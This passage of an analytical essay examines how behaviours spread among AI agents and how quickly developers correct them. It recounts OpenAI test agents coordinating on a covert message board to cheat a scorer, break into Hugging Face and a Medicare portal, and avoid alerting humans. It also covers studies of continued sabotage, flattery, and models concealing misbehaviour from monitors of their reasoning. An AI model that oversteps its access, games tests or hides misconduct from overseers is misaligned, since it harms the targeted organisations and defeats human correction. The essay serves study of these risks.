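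Agents could also pass on restraint. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and put the idea to the board. Another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the plan. Both were using a computer that agents had already broken into, so the objection applied only to that tactic, not to the cheating as a whole.

### Whether the agents took on new goals

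The agents that joined the attack may have been copying what they had seen succeed, as people tend to do, rather than adopting a new goal. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them soon took part. Participation was about 20 per cent until one agent demonstrated that an intrusion worked.

The investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

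| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Most of these agents saw the attack as a new way to pass their original test, so they had mainly picked up a tactic. The agent that directed much of the cheating research seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once the search turned up nothing that would help. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. That description is accurate, but it doesn't imply that the agents had acquired a value that would outlast those tasks.

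The labels are only a rough guide. GPT-5.6 Sol, which assigned them, was one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' motives look more reasonable than they were.

The experiments that agents ran on themselves are better evidence of a new goal. Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to try things that would probably ruin their own chances, so that the others could learn from the result. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off. When another agent pressed it to keep its promise, it wrote that "continuity and fairness says go" and apparently went ahead.

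However, most of these volunteers thought they had already failed, because they had seen the answer to their own test and expected the scorer to detect this. They therefore had little to lose by helping the group. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment prepared to run it on itself, decided the risk to its own task was too high, and cancelled it minutes before submitting. Some agents did work toward a goal outside their assigned task, but few gave up much to do so.

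Nobody gave these agents an unrelated task afterwards to see whether they would still put the group first. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people to what was happening, and none did. A few reported problems to the message board instead, as if the board were in charge. That attitude could be dangerous if it persisted, but the record covers less than a week of work on one test.

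### Shared training as an explanation

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. During part of that training, agents were already leaving each other unauthorised messages. The practice began in May, when an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed and left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it.

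An attempted clean-up makes it possible to separate training from copying, at least roughly. On 6 July OpenAI moved to a fresh version of the software store, which erased the earlier messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had created new message boards at least twice, because the founder of the main board did not know that others had started one several hours earlier.

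These agents had no old messages to copy, so their readiness to set up a board probably came from their weights, the problem they faced, or both. Deleting the shared text removed whatever the earlier agents had told each other, but agents were sharing messages again within two days. The developer's training may have built this habit into the weights by rewarding agents for using such boards, but the events of July can't establish that.

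Text can nevertheless carry information and tools from one model to another. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's systems. There is no sign that they also took on the earlier agents' goals.

### Obedience and role-play

Developers train language models to follow instructions, but a model cannot always identify which text is an instruction. Wijk and colleagues point out that agents may have mistaken requests on the board for orders. One researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. So an agent that does what another agent asks has not necessarily adopted the other agent's aims.

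A related possibility is that the agents were role-playing. Messages on the board were full of references to teams, owners, deadlines and vetoes, and an agent that had read thousands of them might simply have kept writing and acting like a team member.

Obedience can't be the whole explanation, because some agents refused. One concluded that the attack was malicious and stayed away. Another refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen login details. Refusals were rare, though, and many agents that recognised the attack as outside their task joined it anyway. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

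Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whatever the agents' reasons were, but those reasons help predict what would stop the behaviour. An obedient agent should stop when someone with more authority tells it to, and an agent playing a part should stop when the text that sets the scene is no longer in its context. An agent with a lasting value might instead write that value back into its notes after someone deletes it.

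Researchers could test whether a message passes on a value or only prompts obedience by giving copies of a model the same message, varying who seems to have sent it, and then setting the copies an unrelated task. If the message changed behaviour only when it seemed to come from a superior, obedience would be the most likely cause. If it had as much effect when it seemed to come from a stranger, and the effect carried over into the unrelated task, that would be evidence that the copies had adopted a value.

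### Tests of whether a model continues bad behaviour

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, have measured whether a model continues misbehaviour that has already begun. They write a realistic record of an AI agent at work that ends just after the agent starts to do something wrong. They then present the record to another model as that model's own earlier work. The model may continue the misbehaviour, return to the proper task without comment, or admit to what the record shows it doing.

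In one version, the earlier work sabotages AI research. The researchers record whether the model continues the sabotage and whether its reasoning matches what it tells the user. Early results indicate that leading models sometimes continue the sabotage.

This counts as a goal for the current task on the scale. The test is a good way to find out how far a model can be influenced, since a model probably has more reason to be consistent with its own past actions than with someone else's message. For the same reason, the test is likely to overstate how easily one agent could influence another. Models can also sometimes detect that a history is fake, and may then behave differently than they would in real use.

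Misbehaviour can fail to spread even when the rate of continuation is high, because spread also depends on how many copies read each affected copy's text. Suppose that 7 per cent of readers both continue the misbehaviour and write something that has the same effect on others. With ten readers, each affected copy leads on average to 0.7 newly affected copies and the spread dies out, while with 20 readers it leads to 1.4 and the spread grows. The same model could therefore be safe in a small team and unsafe in a company where every copy reads the same workplace chat.

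Misbehaviour also lasts only if the aim behind it is passed on. An agent that works for a long time runs out of room for its history, so it writes a summary and continues from that. If each summary had an 80 per cent chance of preserving a bad aim, only about 11 per cent of bad aims would remain after ten summaries. A test that stops after the first summary can't measure this loss.

In September 2026 a researcher working with the institute announced a larger test, due within weeks, of several routes by which misbehaviour might spread. Comparing the routes would be useful because a model might ignore a doubtful message from another agent but act on the same words in its own memory.

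### Conventions among language models

Experiments with groups of models give clearer evidence that a shared practice can arise with nobody in charge. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues had language models play a naming game in groups of 24 to 200. In each round, two agents each chose a name from a common list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent had a record of only its own recent games and was not told that it belonged to a group.

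Whole groups nevertheless settled on one name. Some names won more often than others, even when single agents initially showed no preference for them, so the bias came from the interactions. The researchers also added agents that always chose the same alternative name. Once there were enough of these agents, the rest of the group switched to that name. The number needed depended on the model and on the name the group was using.

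The agents here passed on a tactic. They gained by matching each other, as drivers do by keeping to the same side of the road, and had no reason to care which name they settled on. A value that required an agent to give something up would not spread for this reason. The result about committed minorities is still relevant to Mallen's worry about long-term goals, because a minority of AIs that never changed their minds could have disproportionate influence. But the experimenters made the committed agents stubborn, so the result does not show that an AI would become stubborn by itself.

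Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides contrary evidence. Ming Li and colleagues studied whether agents there became more alike as they read and answered each other's posts. The site's typical content soon stabilized, but individual agents mostly kept writing as before and hardly adapted to the agents they dealt with. No agent kept a large influence for long. The researchers thought the agents failed to form a common culture because they had no shared memory.

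The agents on Moltbook therefore passed on less than those in the Hugging Face incident, even though they too could read each other's messages. Contact alone was evidently not enough to produce the same amount of transmission. The ExploitGym agents in that incident were nearly all copies of one model, had the same goal, and could gain by using what others had found. Agents on Moltbook had different owners and instructions, and little to gain from agreement. It is unclear which of these differences mattered most.

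Studies of writing style could also miss a change in values. An agent might become more willing to deceive its owner while keeping its usual tone and subjects, and nobody would notice from its posts. Moltbook is evidence against the idea that agents readily absorb whatever they read, but it is weaker evidence about values that show only in what an agent does.

### Written principles under competition

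Chassang simulated what happens to values over many rounds when holding them puts an agent at a disadvantage. In his simulation, 50 farms grow barley and 50 grow hops. Each farm is an AI agent with a short list of written principles, called its constitution, which a language model reads before every decision. The farms meet in pairs, one of each kind, and make beer if both agree to trade. Each farm then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion.

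In each round, 40 farms close and new ones replace them. Each new farm inherits the constitution of an existing one, and farms that invest more are more likely to pass theirs on. A farm that gives half its beer to humans can invest only half as much as a selfish farm with the same harvest. If one farm in 100 started out selfish and constitutions never changed, the selfish share would at first grow by about 40 per cent a round and would pass one half after 15 rounds.

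After each round, however, the language model revises every farm's constitution in light of what happened. Each farm also has a 25 per cent chance that the model will rewrite one principle from scratch, using only the events of the latest round.

Chassang compared four starting constitutions, running each ten times for 100 rounds. The first three required farms to give humans at least half their beer. The fourth allowed them to give 30 per cent if their trading partner was not committed to sharing.

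| Starting constitution | Whom the farm trades with | Beer given to humans, as a share of output | Units of beer given | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Anyone | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | Farms committed to giving at least 40% | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | Farms that give and are also selective about partners | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | As above while average giving is over 40%, otherwise any farm that gives something | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

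Giving declined over time under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with one of the first three were giving only about 6 per cent. Their principles rarely disappeared all at once. Many weakened or acquired conditions, and notes about which seeds grew best displaced others. Farms kept following a rule meant to protect generosity, refusing to trade with some partners, long after most farms had stopped being generous.

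A simple calculation shows why strict enforcement can fail suddenly. Suppose that a fraction *u* of farms are selfish, and that the others give away a fraction *s* of their beer and trade only with each other. A selfish farm meets a willing partner with probability *u* and invests all its beer. An enforcer meets one with probability 1 − *u* and invests 1 − *s*. The two do equally well when

u = (1 − s)(1 − u), or u = (1 − s) / (2 − s)

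With *s* = 0.5, this happens when a third of the farms are selfish. The enforcers become more common below that level and less common above it, where every further loss leaves them with fewer partners.

Pragmatic enforcers are meant to survive such a period by giving less and trading more freely while they are outnumbered. In a simplified mathematical version with only two types of farm, Chassang calculated how long a population would spend in each state if principles very occasionally changed at random. With ten farms and *s* = 0.5, his formula gives strict enforcers about 0.2 per cent of the time. The share for pragmatic enforcers with suitable thresholds is at least half. The simulation only partly agrees, because the pragmatic farms did better than the others but also drifted towards selfishness.

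Competition may not be the only cause of the decline. If each of the ten places on a farm's list is equally likely to be rewritten, 2.5 per cent of farms lose the principle about giving each round, and about half lose it within 27 rounds. But farms faced the same rate of rewriting whichever constitution they started with, so rewriting alone doesn't explain why some constitutions kept humans supplied for longer.

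A principle in this simulation comes close to a lasting value, because it guides one decision after another and passes to new farms. When a farm closes, a new one with a successful farm's constitution replaces it, much as genes spread when their carriers leave more offspring. Farms don't persuade each other to adopt principles, which is the kind of spread Mallen fears. In present systems, people decide how many copies of a model to run, and Chassang acknowledges that the reports on Hugging Face do not suggest that agents made full copies of themselves. He thinks what spread there was closer to Dawkins's memes.

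Copying single ideas instead of whole agents could lead to a different outcome. In the simulation, generosity dies out because generous farms have fewer successors. But a generous principle in a shared memory file would last as long as other agents read it and acted on it, even if the agent that wrote it had earned less. Other agents could keep the principle and discard everything else that agent had written. A harmful principle would persist in the same way.

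The simulated farms could also read each other's constitutions before trading, which let them avoid selfish partners. An agent in real use usually sees only what another agent writes or does, and a selfish agent could write as if it were cooperative. Chassang set the rates of closure and rewriting high to make the simulation cheaper to run, so its 100 rounds can't be converted into days or months of real use.

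## How fast developers correct deployed systems, and in which direction

The rounds of a simulation have no fixed length, but companies have published dates for several real corrections. These dates give a rough idea of how long an unwanted trait can last in an AI system.

A developer's response time is how long it takes to notice the trait, decide to act and get a fix to the running copies. A company that can replace a model overnight gains little from that speed if nobody notices the problem for two months.

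### Fixes from fastest to slowest

The quickest fix is to edit text that the model reads. A chatbot usually begins each conversation by reading a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from its developer. The developer can change this prompt, or a shared memory file, within hours. These edits leave the model's weights unchanged, so the trait can return. In 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins in its answers. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who prefer to keep the goblins.

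A prompt edit works only if the developer controls the prompt. Redwood Research describes a scenario in which a copy of a model, running without permission inside a company, secretly alters system prompts, memory files or the servers that run the model. The company would then have to secure its computers before it could rely on any edit.

A rollback takes longer. In April 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to return all ChatGPT users of one model to an earlier version, because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A rollback also needs an earlier version that lacks the trait.

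Retraining usually takes weeks or months. OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its model GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. Those were planned improvements. An emergency fix might be faster, but the developer would still have to collect examples, train the model and test the result.

Training a new model is the slowest way to correct a system, and a discovery may come too late to affect it. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found out where the goblins came from, so the company relied on the prompt instead.

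### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed at pleasing users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

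OpenAI finished the release on Friday and spent the next two days monitoring usage and feedback. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt late that night and began the rollback on Monday. About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback.

OpenAI could have avoided releasing the sycophantic update, because some of its expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI mistakenly sided with the users and released it. The company has since promised to let concerns like the testers' block a release even when the measurements look good.

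### Grok's extremist posts

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July brought some discarded instructions back into use. Staff saw the offensive replies the next morning. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the chatbot.

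The team then experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok therefore tended to add more hate speech to threads that already contained it. xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

xAI noticed the July problem in less than a night and a morning. Two months earlier, Grok had begun bringing "white genocide" into conversations, which xAI blamed on an employee's unauthorised change. Users of X spotted that problem before the company did, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, and xAI promised to monitor Grok constantly. The monitoring may have helped in July, but public posts praising Hitler are also among the easiest kinds of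 misbehaviour to notice.

Grok's existing posts were harder to deal with. X deleted some of them several hours later (ARY News, *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*, 2025), but by then the nickname had become a popular joke. Within days xAI's new model, Grok 4, had picked it up again. The software developer Simon Willison quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web and found the meme.

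xAI could not clear the web, so it changed the prompt. The new wording told Grok to do its own analysis and not to rely on the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok, of xAI or of its owner, Elon Musk. The same edit was meant to stop Grok from looking up Musk's opinions before answering. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI had said two days earlier that a fix to the underlying model for that habit was "in the works". The prompt came first because it was quick.

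Mallen cites MechaHitler as a trait that spread during use. If xAI's account is right, most of the episode came from every copy receiving the same bad instructions at the same time, rather than from a trait spreading. But the account is the company's own, and a few lines of old text are convenient to blame. The surname episode is the better example of spread, because text about one version changed what a later version called itself.

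### Slower responses in 2026

OpenAI took much longer over two incidents in 2026. Its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. OpenAI attributed the attack to its agents on 20 July, partly by luck. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

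An internal OpenAI team had observed an agent using the unauthorised message board around 26 May, eight weeks before the company connected its agents with the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents using the software store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the store crashed, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. They repaired the security holes, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand that the agents were communicating, or why this mattered. OpenAI accepts that some of these warning signs could have led to an earlier response.

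OpenAI took longer to notice the other incident. On 18 June, one of its agents got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was researching medical spending and accessed files without authorisation. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The company discovered the intrusion only in mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review older activity. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion.

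The government wasn't quick either. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency informed Australia's cyber security service four days after reading it and first asked OpenAI for details a week after that. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion.

| Case | From the start to noticing | From noticing to the first fix |
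|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | About three days | Hours |
| Grok's extremist posts, July 2025 | Less than half a day | Hours |
| Goblins in OpenAI's models | Unknown; first measured in November 2025 | About four months |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Eight days, with earlier signs from May | One day |
| Medicare intrusion, June 2026 | About two months | Not published |

OpenAI may correct its products faster than the 2026 incidents suggest. Both incidents came from its internal training and testing, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards used for its public models. OpenAI says those safeguards would have flagged the attack. Internal use still matters for Mallen's argument because he worries most about AI systems that do long projects inside the companies that built them.

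### Whether noticing or retraining is slower

When a trait is easy to see, retraining a model to remove it takes longer than noticing it. OpenAI needed three days to notice its model's flattery and would have needed weeks to train it away. It avoided most of that wait by restoring a good earlier version.

Noticing a trait that nobody is looking for can take as long as retraining a model, or longer. The Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for about eight weeks, not much less than the ten weeks between major updates to GPT-4o. Faster retraining by OpenAI would not have shortened that delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the attack. Companies may find some incidents only because another company's trouble prompts them to look.

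The published cases probably understate the usual delay, because they exclude traits that nobody has noticed yet. A value that rarely shows in behaviour would be even harder to notice. Redwood Research suggests that AIs with harmful aims may not act on them until they have a good opportunity, in which case there would be little misbehaviour to notice before then.

Deciding was often the slowest step. It explains the release of the GPT-4o update, the advice to let the test run on 27 June, and most of the delay with the goblins, which OpenAI measured in November 2025 but did not find alarming. Better monitoring would not have helped much in these cases, because people had the signal and judged that it did not justify stopping.

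### A race between spread and correction

A simple model shows how fast correction has to be. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how fast a harmful value spreads among AI systems in real use. Suppose that the carriers of a value, whether copies or notes, multiply by *g* each day, and that a correction every *T* days removes a share *c* of them. From one correction to the next, the number of carriers changes by a factor of

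g^T × (1 − c)

The value declines only if this is below 1, so each correction has to come before the carriers have recovered from the last one. The table gives the longest interval between corrections that still allows a decline.

| Share removed by each correction | Longest interval if carriers double daily | Longest interval if carriers double weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 days | 23 days |
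| 99% | 6.6 days | 46 days |
| 99.9% | 10 days | 70 days |

If a value doubles weekly, an update every ten weeks would have to remove slightly more than 99.9 per cent of carriers each time to offset its spread. If the value doubles daily, updates that infrequent would fail, because the value would reach every copy it could long before the next update. A fix every three days, about the time OpenAI took to edit the GPT-4o prompt, would need to remove only 87.5 per cent of carriers even with daily doubling, so crude corrections can work if they come often enough.

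A developer who corrects only after noticing a problem has to include the time spent noticing and deciding in *T*. If the number of carriers doubles every week, one carrier becomes 256 in eight weeks.

Shared context that the developer has not cleared lowers *c*. Suppose that retraining removes the value from a share *a* of the carriers, but that a share *r* of those copies then pick it up again from old notes. The share that stays clean is

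c = a(1 − r)

If *a* is 99 per cent and *r* is 20 per cent, *c* falls to about 79 per cent. With weekly doubling, the longest workable interval drops from 46 days to 16. Even perfect retraining, with *a* at 100 per cent, would lengthen the interval by less than half a day. Clearing half of the notes would lengthen it to about 22 days if doing so cut *r* to 10 per cent.

The model overstates the difficulty of the developer's task by assuming that corrections leave *g* unchanged, when some of the best ones reduce it. For example, xAI's edit to the Grok 4 prompt left the meme on the web but made Grok less likely to use it. The growth also can't continue once most copies have the value.

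In another respect, the model overstates how well correction works, because it treats every carrier as equally easy to find. Real checks find the obvious carriers first. If those left after each round are harder to detect, as the drift hypothesis predicts, *c* will shrink over time, and a schedule that worked at first may stop working.

### When retraining builds a value in

So far, retraining has worked against the value that has spread, whereas natural selection did not work against dairying. The lactase variant closed the gap between genes and culture by making milk more useful to adults, and farmers kept milking. Retraining could also close a gap this way, by fitting the model to the value that has spread. Whether retraining opposes that value or reinforces it depends on what the training rewards and what text it uses.

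The GPT-4o update is an example of training with the wrong reward. OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 3 points higher on user feedback. If feedback has a weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the total advantage of flattery is

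3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1

When feedback has a weight of 10 per cent, flattery loses 0.6 points, so training reduces it. Raising the weight to 30 per cent makes flattery gain 0.2 points, so training increases it. The direction reverses at 25 per cent, even though the preferences of the users and the developer stay the same.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published how much each change contributed. Still, user feedback could build in a value that spread during use. If users enjoyed talking to copies that held the value, they would press thumbs-up, and the next round of training would make the value more common. If the value annoyed them, training would make it less common. This signal would not correct a value that users never saw, such as a readiness to help other agents cheat.

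The goblins show how a trait can enter through the training data. OpenAI trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward for playful language, which happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as the rest did. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt as in responses with it.

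OpenAI then found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Earlier models can write some of these examples. If a developer trains a model on outputs that contain a habit, the model produces more of it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor had.

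The goblin case began in training, not in conversations between copies, and it was harmless. But a value that arose during use could follow the same path if developers trained on transcripts of that use. The case also shows that a developer who retrains before noticing a value may strengthen it, because they have no reason to keep it out of the data. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack may be a more serious example, as its training overlapped with the first message board.

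### What passes from one generation to the next

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that many behaviours will pass to future models by default. Developers train new models partly on text from older ones, such as worked solutions to problems. They choose this text for its correct solutions, so one might expect it to pass on skills but not values.

Some experiments suggest that filtering out a misbehaviour may not filter out the value behind it. In one that Forethought cites, a student model acquired its teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every example in which the teacher acted on them. In another, a student acquired one of its teacher's preferences from text that other models had screened for signs of that preference. Removing goblins by searching for the word "goblin" may therefore have been an unusually easy case.

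Models also learn from what people write about AI on the web. Forethought notes that training a model on text saying AI systems behave badly can make it behave badly too, although later training removes most of this effect. A model might similarly learn from descriptions of "Grok" or "Claude". Grok 4 found the MechaHitler meme through a web search, and a prompt could block such searches. If the meme had been in its training data, the prompt might have had to counteract what the model's weights had already learned.

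Forethought expects narrow, easily noticed behaviours to be simple to correct, because a developer can write training examples against them. General attitudes, and goals that require a model to be consistent across many situations, could take much longer to change. On this view, flattery that shows up within a weekend should be simple to correct, while the ambitious long-term aims that Mallen discusses could take much longer if models ever had them.

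Users can also resist a correction. According to Forethought, OpenAI found it hard to withdraw GPT-4o because people had become used to its manner. Other companies' software may also depend on what a model will and won't do, so a change can break products that the developer has never seen. Forethought recommends writing training examples and tests for important changes in behaviour before anyone needs them. A company could then make a correction faster, and also decide on it faster because it could see the drawbacks beforehand.

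### Whether selection by tests removes harmful values

A developer who keeps the models that do best on tests is selecting among them. Eicher (2026) simulates this selection over many generations in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model has a set of beliefs, and each belief has one number for how well it scores on the developer's test and another for how much good or harm it does. Models that score higher contribute more to the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well and does harm, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Flattery in GPT-4o fits this definition, since test users liked it and it served them badly.

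The outcome depends mostly on the correlation ρ between score and real value. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs in the simplest version is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The deceptive share starts at 25 per cent when test scores are uncorrelated with real value (ρ = 0), about 10 per cent when ρ is 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect. Selection then brought the models to similar test scores whatever the correlation was. When the correlation was zero, the deceptive share ended at about 35 per cent, and a developer who saw only the scores could not have told this population from a good one.

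Selecting more strongly for high scores made the population settle sooner, but the final deceptive share stayed between 19 and 21 per cent. This counts against the idea that developers can win the race just by correcting faster, because faster correction towards a flawed test makes the flaws permanent sooner.

Eicher tried several remedies. New test questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs, on their own, lowered the models' average real value. Evaluators that gradually improved at recognising harm cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' test scores also fell, which a company might not accept. When he combined both remedies with mutation, which swaps beliefs at random between generations, the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points and the scores held up. Mutation by itself only raised the scores. It introduces new beliefs for selection to act on, which helps if the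 tests are good but can otherwise do harm.

The simulation contains no language models, its beliefs act independently, and its evaluators are all alike. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. The simulation is most useful as a warning that a model can pass a test without having good values, even when there is no deliberate cheating.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model how AI systems respond to penalties when they can evade the test. People in the model restrict systems they judge to be selfish. If penalties are weak, selfish behaviour still benefits the system. If they are very strong, a system does better by appearing aligned or evading the test than by being aligned, so genuine compliance prevails only under intermediate penalties. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues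 penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving and concealed it. Such a correction makes a value harder to notice next time, without removing it or making it more common.

### How long a correction lasts

Even a successful correction can wear off. Lo and Zhao expect alignment that people impose through control to erode once the control ends, unless something continues to reward it. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study the same problem in a single agent that learns from rewards. People first reward the agent for following a rule of conduct, but later training rewards it only for finishing the task.

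In a simplified version of their model, an agent that has received *n* rewards for following the rule and *m* for breaking it follows the rule with probability

n / (n + m)

An agent rewarded 1,000 times for following the rule will break it half the time only after another 1,000 rewards for breaking it. With 10,000 rewards for following the rule, reaching that point takes ten times as long. Long training in good conduct therefore protects against a complete reversal, but it doesn't prevent violations. After 1,000 rewards for following the rule and 100 for breaking it, the agent would already break it about 9 per cent of the time. An agent that remembers only its recent experience changes faster. Brennan and colleagues found similar effects of memory in small neural networks, but do not claim that large language models learn in the same way.

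If they do, the calculation would apply equally to a harmful value that training had rewarded by mistake. A developer who let user feedback reinforce that value through five updates would need far more training to remove it than one who caught it after the first update.
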